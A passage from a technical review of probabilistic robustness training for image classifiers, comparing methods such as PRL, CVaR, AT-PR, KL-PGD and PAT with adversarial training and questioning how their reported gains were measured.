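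## What the methods' own authors measured

Robey and colleagues tested PRL on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). On CIFAR-10 and SVHN they trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, for 115 epochs and drew perturbations uniformly from a box of half-width 8/255, where 1 is the full brightness range. On MNIST they used a four-layer network and a much larger half-width of 0.3.

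The PRL paper compared PRL with ordinary training, noise augmentation, a tilted loss and five forms of adversarial training. FGSM training takes one gradient step to find a harmful perturbation, and PGD training on CIFAR-10 takes ten. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss when the attack changes the network's output probabilities. MART gives extra weight to images the network tends to get wrong, and DALE adds random noise to the gradient search.

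The noise average in the next table is the share of correct predictions over 100 random perturbations of each test image. ProbAcc(ρ) also uses 100 perturbations per image, and in this table it covers all test images, including those the network misclassifies without perturbation.

### Where PRL's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from

| Training | Clean | Noise average | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
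|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21 | 91.15 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 84.42 | 82.11 | 76.46 |
| FGSM | 84.96 | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.50 | 82.85 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 80.25 | 79.38 | 79.12 | 78.65 |
| MART | 81.54 | 81.32 | 80.44 | 80.21 | 79.62 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
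| PRL | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

PRL has the highest quantile accuracy at all three tolerances, and its clean accuracy is only 0.6 points below that of ordinary training. At ρ = 0.01, PRL leads DALE by 5.65 points and FGSM training by 5.70 in the table from Robey and colleagues, although they describe the lead as more than six points over every baseline.

PRL's lead over adversarial training comes entirely from clean accuracy, where it is 9.0 points ahead of DALE. Random noise at ρ = 0.01 lowers PRL's accuracy by 5.3 points and DALE's by 1.9. Among the images that each network classifies correctly when clean, DALE is ahead, with about 98% to PRL's 94%.

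They also state that PRL's lead grows as ρ gets smaller. Its lead over ordinary training does grow, from 5.1 points at ρ = 0.1 to 9.4 at ρ = 0.01, but its lead over PGD training shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.2. If the trends between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01 continued on a logarithmic scale, which is a crude assumption, DALE would overtake PRL at a tolerance of about two errors in 100,000 perturbations. DALE probably does overtake PRL at some tolerance, because its adversarial accuracy is about 50% and PRL's is below 1%.

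One hundred draws are also too few to test a tolerance of 1% precisely. An image with a true p of 0.02 passes about 40% of the time, and one with p = 0.01 fails 26% of the time. If the values of p were spread evenly around the threshold, the test would on average behave like one with a tolerance of nearly 2%. This raises the scores of networks with many borderline images, including PRL's and the ordinary one. It probably adds less than a point to PRL's score, because PRL's quantile accuracy changes by only two points between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01.

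### Smaller leads on SVHN and MNIST

On SVHN, PRL reaches a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 91.7%. Noise augmentation comes second with 94.7% and 89.9%, which puts it 1.8 points behind on ProbAcc(0.01). PRL has less to recover on SVHN because random noise does less damage there than on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network's ProbAcc(0.01) is five points below its clean accuracy on SVHN, compared with 15 points on CIFAR-10.

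On MNIST, PRL's ProbAcc(0.01) is 98.54% and PGD training's is 98.34%. Adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy there, so PRL gets no advantage from higher clean accuracy. The gap is 20 of the 10,000 test images, and a different random initialization could easily produce it. Robey and colleagues give one figure per method, without error bars, and don't mention repeated runs. Sampling error in the test images could also explain the MNIST lead, though the CIFAR-10 leads are far too large for that.

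A few entries in these tables also look doubtful. On SVHN, PGD training and TRADES have the same ProbAcc(0.01), 83.82%, although PGD training is almost five points ahead at ρ = 0.05. On MNIST, the ordinary network has the same ProbAcc, 97.96%, at ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Either match could be a coincidence, but copying errors seem at least as likely.

### Noise augmentation without a gain

The strangest result in the CIFAR-10 table is that noise augmentation gives almost the same figures as ordinary training in every column. Both networks lose 3.1 points of accuracy on average under noise, though the one trained on noisy images should be about as accurate on new images with the same noise as on clean ones.

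Wang and colleagues had earlier run nearly the same comparison and found a clear gain. They trained a larger network, a 28-layer wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. Their noise was uniform in a box of half-width 0.157 (roughly 8/255) or 0.5, measured in rescaled pixel values. The table gives their test accuracies, averaged over the noise when noise was added.

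| Tested on | Ordinary training | Noise, 0.157 | Noise, 0.5 | PGD, 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Noise, 0.157 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Noise, 0.5 | 57.6 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 86.1 |

Training with noise at 0.157 raised accuracy under that noise by three points, to slightly above the same model's clean accuracy. The 2022 baseline should have shown this pattern.

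A second check comes from Rice and colleagues, who measured the L^q norm of the loss over a box of half-width 0.03 (about 8/255). A larger q puts more weight on the highest losses. Lower values in the table are better.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 |
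| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 |

Noise augmentation lowered the mean loss by 11% and the norm at q = 100 by 45%. So training on the mean alone improved the tail proportionally more than it improved the mean.

Most likely, something was wrong with the 2022 baseline, such as a bug or noise much weaker than in the test. Differences in network size or training schedule could explain some of the discrepancy, but they would hardly explain why there was no effect at all.

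PRL may itself have been a form of noise augmentation, as it would be if cross-validation picked a ρ of 1 or more. PRL beats ordinary training by 2.5 points on average accuracy under noise. Wang and colleagues' noise training beat ordinary training by 3.0 points with one draw per image, and five draws worked about as well. A noise augmentation baseline that worked could therefore have matched PRL on this measure. It is unknown how much of PRL's nine-point lead at ρ = 0.01 would remain against such a baseline.

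Wang and colleagues plotted the share of perturbations classified correctly for each of the 10,000 test images. Both the noise-trained and the PGD-trained network were right on practically all perturbations of more than 80% of the images. For most of the remaining images, the PGD-trained network was wrong on practically all perturbations, while the noise-trained network was often right on some of them. The noise-trained network's higher average came from these partly robust images. They count as failures in ProbAcc(0.01), and tail training could in principle turn some of them into successes.

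The same split explains an apparent conflict in the CIFAR-10 table of Robey and colleagues, where PGD training scores seven points lower than ordinary training on the noise average but three points higher on ProbAcc(0.01). An image that the network always gets wrong counts as a full error on both measures. An image that it gets wrong on 5% of perturbations still counts as a full error on ProbAcc(0.01), but as only a twentieth of an error in the average.

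### What mean training was meant to achieve

Wang and colleagues presented average accuracy under noise as a separate measure for cases where perturbations arise by chance, and argued that noise augmentation is the right way to train for it. They were not looking for a halfway point between noise augmentation and adversarial training. PGD training took about six times as long as noise augmentation and scored roughly four points lower on this measure at both noise levels. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that PGD training was still fairly effective, and it held up much better under the larger noise than noise training at 0.157 did.

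They also argued that robustness to random noise carries over from training images to test images more reliably than robustness to attack does. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 67.3% on the training images and 40.1% on the test images, a gap of 27 points. For clean accuracy and accuracy under noise, the largest gap for any network was 8.8 points. Their theory also supports the claim. For the mean loss, they proved an upper bound on the gap that grows with the logarithm of the network's width. For the adversarial loss, they cited a lower bound on a standard measure of complexity that grows with the square root of the input dimension. As they noted, high complexity doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, so the measured gaps are the stronger evidence.

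In another experiment, they trained a small network on MNIST with Gaussian noise and multiplied the loss on images of the digit 8 by 100, to imitate a class that is dangerous to miss. Under noise, the ordinary network's loss was several orders of magnitude higher than the noise-trained network's. After 1,000 epochs, the noise-trained network had a lower loss on noisy test images than the ordinary one had on clean images. The ordinary network had overfitted badly by then, so stopping its training earlier would have narrowed the gap.

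### Does weighting the tail add anything?

To isolate the effect of a tail objective, one has to compare it with the mean loss on the same kind of random draws. The tilted loss might have served as a second tail objective in the 2022 comparison, but it is unclear whether the tilt was over perturbations or training examples. Robey and colleagues give a formula that tilts over perturbations, and their appendix cites it when listing the values of t. Their experiments section, however, lists the method as a variant of ordinary training and calls it TERM, the name of a method that tilts over training examples.

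The results fit a tilt over examples better than a tilt over perturbations. On all three datasets, the tilted loss has a lower ProbAcc(0.01) than ordinary training (94.2% against 96.7% on MNIST). Training with extra weight on the worst noise should not make a network less robust to that noise than training without noise. At the smallest t tried, 0.1, a tilt over perturbations would have been almost equal to the mean loss used in noise augmentation, so cross-validation on quantile accuracy should have found a setting at least as good as noise augmentation. If the tilt was over examples, PRL is the only tail objective over perturbations in the comparison. The appendix gives a range of q for the norm method of Rice and colleagues, but the CIFAR-10 table has no row for it.

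Rice and colleagues made the comparison on MNIST with a box of half-width 0.3. They trained some networks on the L^q norm of the loss, estimated from 50 random draws per image. With q = 1, this norm is the mean loss, and training on it is noise augmentation with many draws. They trained other networks with 25 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), taking two gradient-guided steps per sample to keep the number of iterations the same. The columns again show the norm of the loss on test images.

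| Training on MNIST | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 |
| Random draws, q = 1 | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 |
| Random draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 |
| Random draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 |
| HMC, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 |
| HMC, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 |
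| PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 |

This is better evidence for tail training than the CIFAR-10 table, because the baseline clearly works. With random draws, training at q = 10 instead of q = 1 cut the norm at q = 100 by 40%. It also lowered the mean loss, even though the q = 1 network trained on that loss directly. The weight on hard perturbations may have reduced overfitting, or the lower mean loss may be chance variation.

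Raising q from 10 to 1,000 made hardly any further difference with random draws, since 50 draws include few points from the tail, but it helped with HMC. At q = 10, however, HMC was worse than random draws on three of the four measures. PGD training had by far the lowest loss at q = 100 and above.

Rice and colleagues called these training results preliminary. They also tried this training on CIFAR-10 and found it promising but difficult because it needed so many samples, and they left open how best to estimate the norm during training. They reported losses instead of accuracies, and these can't be converted into quantile accuracy because a lower loss may mean fewer errors or only less confidence in the same errors.

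Their results depended heavily on the perturbation set. In a test with spatial changes, they rotated, rescaled, cropped and flipped the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which involves only a handful of random quantities. Noise augmentation, here training on random changes of this kind, cut the mean loss from 0.444 to 0.186 and the highest loss their sampler found from 5.6 to 2.0. In the pixel box, noise augmentation lowered the loss under PGD by only about a fifth, from 18.1 to 14.2. This is consistent with the fact that random draws can cover a set with few dimensions quite well.

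### Adversarial training at a single setting

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PRBench, criticises this literature for using inconsistent measures across papers. It also criticises the literature for comparing against too few forms of adversarial training, despite earlier signs that adversarial training also improves robustness to random noise. The second criticism applies more to Wang and colleagues, who used one adversarial baseline, than to Robey and colleagues, who used five.

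The bigger weakness of the 2022 comparison is how Robey and colleagues tuned those five methods. They searched over five sample sizes, five numbers of threshold steps and eight values of ρ for PRL, but took the penalty weights for TRADES and MART from earlier papers and used the same attack settings for nearly all the adversarial methods. They don't report any adversarial training with a radius smaller than the test radius.

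With one exception, all three groups tested their noise-trained networks on the same kind of noise as in training. Wang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on Cauchy noise, which has more extreme values, and it still did fairly well under uniform noise. Using the training noise is a fair test of whether a method lowers the quantity it was designed to lower, and the methods broadly do. But Robey and colleagues made the larger claim that PRL effectively balances average- and worst-case performance. High accuracy on random draws can't establish the worst-case half of this claim or show how the network would handle a different kind of noise.

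The comparison also doesn't settle whether PRL offers a better trade-off than adversarial training, because the attack radius and the penalty weight in TRADES both affect how much clean accuracy a network loses. A radius of 8/255 makes sense for someone who expects attacks of that size, but it is far too large for someone who cares only about random noise from the same box, because random noise moves an image towards the decision boundary much less than an attacker can. A PGD-trained network with a radius of 1/255 or 2/255 would probably keep much more of its clean accuracy. To match PRL's 88.55% on CIFAR-10, it would need a clean accuracy of about 90.5% if it lost as little to noise as DALE does, and somewhat more if the smaller radius made it less robust.

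## Tests against attackers, and training that adds an attack search

Robey and colleagues also used PGD to attack every network in their comparison. The table gives the adversarial accuracies in per cent, with perturbations limited to the same boxes as in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.25 | 2.72 | 0.01 |
| Noise augmentation | 1.08 | 2.08 | 5.23 |
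| Tilted loss | 8.93 | 18.33 | 11.27 |
| L^q norm | 3.24 | 18.30 | 3.91 |
| FGSM | 43.50 | 32.82 | 19.34 |
| PGD | 47.07 | 44.89 | 94.45 |
| TRADES | 48.54 | 54.89 | 94.76 |
| MART | 48.90 | 45.23 | 94.13 |
| PRL | 0.71 | 3.11 | 26.03 |

PRL gives essentially no protection on the two colour-image datasets. On CIFAR-10, its network withstands the attack on about 71 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 125 for the ordinary network and more than 4,700 for the PGD-trained one. A weak attack can't explain scores this low, because each successful attack finds a real error and a stronger attack could only lower PRL's 0.71%.

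The 26% on MNIST is harder to interpret. Some of this protection may be real, because MNIST images have only 784 pixels and random noise comes closer to matching an attack in fewer dimensions. But the MNIST attack took only ten steps, and the figure is an upper bound.

The norm method of Rice and colleagues does little better, although its sampler follows gradients. Its ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10, 74.8%, is also the lowest of any method. The tilted loss has the highest adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the methods that don't search for attacks, even though its network makes more errors under random noise than the ordinary network. This combination is odd, and PGD may have missed some of that network's errors.

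### The sweep over ρ

Robey and colleagues nevertheless present PRL as a bridge between the average and the worst case. As evidence, they trained networks at different values of ρ and plotted clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy. As ρ fell, adversarial accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell.

The sweep and the table can both be right, because they may describe different networks. Cross-validation may well have picked a large ρ for the tabulated results. The CIFAR-10 network with 93.8% clean accuracy has almost no adversarial accuracy, so it is a poor example of balancing average-case and worst-case performance. Any protection from a smaller ρ comes with lower clean accuracy, as with adversarial training. Bungert and colleagues' version of PRL had a clean accuracy of 81.7% at ρ = 0.01, lower than the 84.4% that Robey and colleagues report for PGD training.

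It is also unclear why a smaller ρ should help against an attacker when each image gets only 20 random draws, since even the worst of them is an ordinary random perturbation, far from anything a search would find. Lowering ρ also increases the factor 1/(ρM) in the weight updates. With M = 20, this factor is 5 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.0125 at ρ = 4. This 400-fold difference acts much like a change in the learning rate and could explain some of the effect in the sweep.

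### Accuracy that disappears under another attack

PRBench, the later benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, tests a CVaR-trained network with several attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.17 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
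| CVaR | 89.91 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 50.86 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 46.34 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 54.09 | 53.15 | 50.84 | 48.99 |

Under a ten-step PGD attack, the CVaR network seems nearly as robust as the PGD-trained one, and its clean accuracy is six points higher. Its robustness disappears under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients but uses the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score instead of the cross-entropy loss.

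A score of zero means the attack found a harmful perturbation for every test image that the network classifies correctly. The 33.45% of images still classified correctly under 20-step PGD therefore all have harmful perturbations that PGD failed to find.

The most likely reason is that the gradients of the cross-entropy loss gave PGD poor search directions. This is an inference from two results. Doubling the number of PGD steps lowers the CVaR network's accuracy by 8.3 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 1.4, so PGD was still far from finished on the CVaR network after ten steps. Replacing the loss then reduces the CVaR network's accuracy to zero, but lowers the PGD-trained network's by only 0.3 points.

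Gradients may mislead a search because the loss surface is so rough that the local slope is a poor guide to where high losses lie, or because the network is overconfident, like the defence that Croce and Hein examined. Roughness should hinder the Carlini–Wagner attack too, so overconfidence seems the better explanation. Rescaling the output scores, which is Croce and Hein's remedy, would test this explanation.

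Under the same ten-step PGD attack, PRL had an accuracy of 0.71% in the 2022 experiments, while the CVaR network had 41.79% in PRBench. PRBench also lists EVaR training under CVaR, and its CVaR network's clean accuracy is four points lower than PRL's, so the training settings probably differed. Either way, accuracy under PGD is a poor guide to the robustness of networks trained this way.

This also casts doubt on the sweep over ρ. Like the networks trained at small ρ in that sweep, PRBench's CVaR network has lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD, yet AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Repeating the sweep with AutoAttack would show whether any of the bridge is real. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) compared attacks on CIFAR-10 and ran AutoAttack with 100 iterations and five restarts, a much more thorough search than PGD with ten steps.

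### An attacker who only repeats random draws

An attacker can defeat a probabilistic guarantee without gradients by drawing random perturbations until one causes an error. If each draw causes an error with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An image with p = 0.01 meets a tolerance of 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 draws has a 63% chance of finding an error.

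| p | Error within 100 draws | Error within 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

This attacker needs no knowledge of the network, only the ability to submit many versions of an image and see which one succeeds. Quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 is a poor measure of this risk, because the usual test, with 100 draws per image, counts the network as correct on an image even if it misclassifies one draw. An attacker who made the same draws would have succeeded on that image.

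Not every image that passes is vulnerable, since many have a p far below the tolerance, but the guarantee allows p = 0.01 on all of them. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over a million random attempts, p must be about 10⁻⁸. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, even that tolerance protects against an attacker who searches only within a tenth of the allowed radius.

Repetition also matters without an attacker. If a camera films a still scene at 30 frames a second, with independent noise in each frame, a classifier with p = 0.01 makes an error about every three seconds. Someone who chooses ρ therefore has to know how often the system will face a new perturbation, and whether it can average over several frames or must act on each one.

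### When nobody chooses the perturbation

Supporters of probabilistic robustness reasonably reply that many perturbations, such as sensor noise, don't come from an attacker looking for the network's weak points. Like Webb and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues consider a small residual risk acceptable in many applications.

Robey and colleagues blame rare perturbations for the accuracy loss in worst-case training, and they cite work that attributes adversarial examples to regions of very small volume. If they are right, training that ignores those regions preserves accuracy at little risk from random noise. But an attacker can still target those regions, so this training suits only users who don't expect an attack.

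The reply holds when the perturbations are generated independently of the classifier's answers. Dust on a lens and sensor noise normally meet this condition. The reply fails for a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, where someone gains from an error and can try again.

Some cases fall between random changes and malicious attacks. Suppose a website's filter wrongly blocks holiday photographs, and users crop or resave them until the filter accepts them. Because users keep only the versions that pass, the distribution of images on the site differs from the distribution of single random changes, even if every individual change was random. If the filter also wrongly accepts some images, the same behaviour will get some prohibited pictures through.

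The reply is also not a reason to choose tail training, because adversarial training lowers p too, and in PRBench it lowers p further than CVaR does. For a user who cares only about random noise, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy each method loses in lowering p.

### AT-PR and the widest error region

AT-PR, short for adversarial training for probabilistic robustness, aims for a low p but uses an attack search to find its training points. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method runs PGD from several starting points and explores the decision boundary around the results. Around each harmful perturbation, it estimates the largest neighbourhood in which every point is an error. It then trains on the perturbation with the largest such neighbourhood:

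$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\{\delta^{\mathrm{PGD}}\}} k\quad\text{such that every point within distance }k\text{ of }x+\delta\text{ is an error}$$

Suppose three PGD runs on one image end at these invented points:

| End point | Loss | Half-width of its error neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 0.1/255 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.5/255 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.9/255 |

Ordinary adversarial training with restarts would use A, which has the highest loss. AT-PR would use C, on the theory that a wide error region contributes more to p than a narrow one.

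In 3,072 dimensions, however, a wide neighbourhood can have almost no probability. A cubic neighbourhood half as wide as the whole box fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the box's volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. An error region that holds 1% of the perturbations must therefore extend far beyond any such cube inside it. If AT-PR lowers p, it must move a long stretch of the decision boundary, because correcting errors only within the neighbourhood would barely change p.

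With a flat boundary, AT-PR would choose the same point as ordinary adversarial training. A two-class linear classifier with weight vector w has such a boundary. If its score is positive when it is right, an error with score −m has a neighbourhood of errors with half-width m/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss also rises with m, so the point with the highest loss has the widest neighbourhood. The two methods can therefore differ only where the boundary curves or an image has several separate error regions.

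In PRBench, they do have similar results. The table compares them with KL-PGD, another form of adversarial training. ProbAcc covers only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation.

| Training | Clean | ProbAcc(0.01) | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 46.34 | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 44.01 | 160 |
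| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 44.77 | 27 |

Compared with PGD training, AT-PR gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy, loses 2.3 points under AutoAttack, and takes more than five times as long to train. It improves ProbAcc, the measure it targets, by only 0.2 points. Under uniform noise of half-width 0.12, about four times the usual radius, its average accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for PGD training.

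### KL-PGD, a simpler change to the search

Zhang and colleagues created KL-PGD to separate the effect of the search from that of the training loss. Ordinary PGD searches for a perturbation that raises the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. KL-PGD, like TRADES, searches for one that changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible from those for the clean image, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL-PGD then trains with cross-entropy on the resulting image, as PGD training does, without the penalty that TRADES adds.

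The difference matters most for images that the network already gets wrong. PGD pushes such an image further from its correct label, so the network trains on an even harder version of it. A search that ignores the label moves the prediction away from its current wrong answer, sometimes towards the right one. This may be why KL-PGD keeps more clean accuracy, though the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

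KL-PGD has higher clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy than AT-PR, and takes about a sixth of the time. In the table, AT-PR leads only on ProbAcc, by 0.1 points, and under noise of half-width 0.12, by 0.7 points. If images that are misclassified even without perturbation are counted as failures, KL-PGD also has the higher ProbAcc, at about 85.9% to 84.8%.

KL-PGD also overfits less. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD is 14.6 points higher on the training images than on the test images, compared with 25.0 points for PGD training and 27.4 for AT-PR.

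Zhang and colleagues conclude that the divergence is the more effective basis for generating attacks, using a composite score that gives equal weight to clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, overfitting and training time. Someone who cares only about attackers would still prefer PGD training, which is 1.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. But the divergence gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy in exchange for those 1.6 points. This is a much better trade-off than CVaR's, which gains six points of clean accuracy but loses all 46 points of adversarial accuracy.

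### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also combines a search with a probabilistic goal. Its method, PAT, starts from a lower bound on 1 − p, the probability that a random perturbation does no harm.

The bound compares two distributions over images. One, r, is Gaussian noise around the clean image. The other, v, covers all possible images and gives more probability to those with a high loss for the correct label:

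$$v(x')=\frac{e^{cL(x')}}{Z}$$

Here L(x′) is the loss on image x′, c is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the noise around an image rarely overlaps with the high-loss images, the network should be robust there, so the method aims to push the two distributions apart. The theorem states that

$$1-p\;\ge\;1-\frac{\ln Z-H(r)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,v)}{\gamma}$$

where H(r) is the entropy of the noise, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is the smallest value of cL at any misclassified image.

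Most of these terms cancel. By the definition of v,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,v)=\ln Z-H(r)-c\,\mathbb{E}_r[L]$$

so the numerator of the fraction is just c times the mean loss under noise. The constant γ also contains a factor of c. Writing ℓ_min for the smallest loss at any misclassified image, the theorem becomes

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_r[L]}{\ell_{\min}}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_r[L]}{\ln 2}$$

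This is Markov's inequality. An error has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so errors contribute at least 0.69p to the mean loss. If the mean loss is 0.05, for example, p is at most 7.2%.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir confirm in an appendix that the numerator equals the scaled mean noise loss. If γ stays fixed, as they assume, raising the bound means minimising the mean loss under Gaussian noise. Noise augmentation already does this with one random draw per image and no search.

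### Weights that cancel the search

In its exact form, PAT has the same objective, the mean noise loss, but estimates its gradient less directly. It draws perturbed images from a third distribution, proportional to r(x′) exp(cL(x′)), which favours images that are both close to the original and harmful. This is the distribution that the imagined opponent chooses in the tilted loss with t = c. PAT then weights each sample in proportion to exp(−cL), which cancels the preference for harmful images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the mean noise loss as the number of samples per image grows.

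The version they train differs in that it uses only one perturbation per image and normalises the weights over a batch of 256 different images. With c = 0.42, an image with a loss of 10 would get about 1.5% of the weight of an image with zero loss, so training would concentrate on the easiest images. To prevent this, they replace c in the weights with β = 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of one with zero loss, so the weights are almost equal.

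Such a small β no longer cancels the search, so the theoretical objective changes. If the sampler were exact and the batches large, PAT would follow the gradient of a tilted loss over perturbations with t = c − β, or 0.419, while giving slightly less weight to vulnerable images. Under this mild tilt, a perturbation with a loss of 1 counts about 1.5 times as much as one with zero loss. The tilted loss is never below the mean, so it gives a looser bound on p than noise augmentation's objective.

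The actual search is far from an exact sampler. It starts from an image of pure random noise and takes 100 steps, each of which adds a little Gaussian noise and then moves towards a lower value of

$$0.3\,\|x'-x\|_2^2-0.42\,L(x')$$

An exact sampler of this kind, known as Langevin dynamics, would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at their step size, but they use 0.001. The search is therefore almost deterministic and behaves like an attack that maximises the loss minus a penalty on squared distance.

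This departure from the theory is probably essential, because noise would obscure the photograph in exact samples. With a distance weight of 0.3, the Gaussian r has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel value before truncation, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. As implemented, PAT is best understood as adversarial training with a soft Euclidean limit, and its probabilistic derivation explains little of what it does.

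### Where PAT's gains come from

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir compare PAT with AT-PR and six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They test each network at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2 and report the average share of perturbations that do no harm. PAT has the highest average at every noise scale, on both datasets and with both networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2.

The table compares PAT with PGD training and with a version of PAT that omits the weights. The first three columns of figures give accuracy under noise at scale 0.2, and the last three give accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255.

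| Dataset and network | Noise: PGD | Noise: PAT, no weights | Noise: PAT | Attack: PGD | Attack: PAT, no weights | Attack: PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 46.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 17.3 |

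In three of the four rows, training without the weights achieves most or all of the gain over PGD training, so that gain must come mainly from the different search. The weights appear to add about three points for the larger network, but they add less than one for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100.

Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to produce a three-point gain, which may instead come from chance variation between training runs. The tables give one figure per setting, without error bars. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the gains from adding the same weights to PGD training consistent, but accuracy under noise rose in only three of the four settings and fell on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Adding the weights to FGSM training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42.6% in one setting and left it near zero in the other three. One-step training such as FGSM is known to collapse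 abruptly in some runs, so the weights probably have little to do with that jump.

In the attack columns, PAT's adversarial accuracy is just as low without the weights. This also contradicts their explanation that the accuracy is lower because the weights stop the network from concentrating on extreme perturbations.

A better explanation is that PAT's training search doesn't match the test attack. PAT penalises Euclidean distance, so its search moves the most influential pixels furthest, whereas the test attack can move every pixel by the full 8/255. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) cites earlier findings that training against PGD under one measure of distance may not protect against PGD under another. The PGD-trained baseline has the advantage because its training attack had the same per-pixel limit as the test attack.

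Under noise, PAT may instead have the advantage. The baselines were trained for a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), while the noise tests use scales three to six times as large. PAT's search has no fixed radius, so it can produce larger changes to individual pixels. At the smallest noise scale, 0.1, PAT leads the best baseline by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

That small lead depends on whether the count includes images that are misclassified when clean. The figures must leave them out, because PAT's accuracy under noise is higher than its clean accuracy. With those images included, the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at scale 0.1 are about 78.8% for PAT and 79.4% for clean logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. At scale 0.2, PAT still leads, by 66.5% to 65.6%.

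PAT is also slow to train, taking about seven minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10 with one recent GPU. Its search has ten times as many steps as the baselines'. The comparison includes no network trained with CVaR or noise augmentation, although the bound behind PAT leads directly to noise augmentation. Two faster baselines would test whether PAT needs its probabilistic components: noise augmentation at scales of 0.1 to 0.2, and PGD training within a Euclidean ball of a similar size to PAT's perturbations.

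## When the perturbations at test time differ from those in training

CVaR, EVaR and the tilted loss all contain an average over the perturbation distribution r, so researchers have to choose r before training, and they usually pick uniform or Gaussian noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that users rarely know the true distribution and that it can vary with the input. For instance, a camera's noise may be stronger in dark parts of a picture, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. A network that meets a 1% tolerance under the chosen r may be far outside it under the noise it encounters in use.

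### Three kinds of noise

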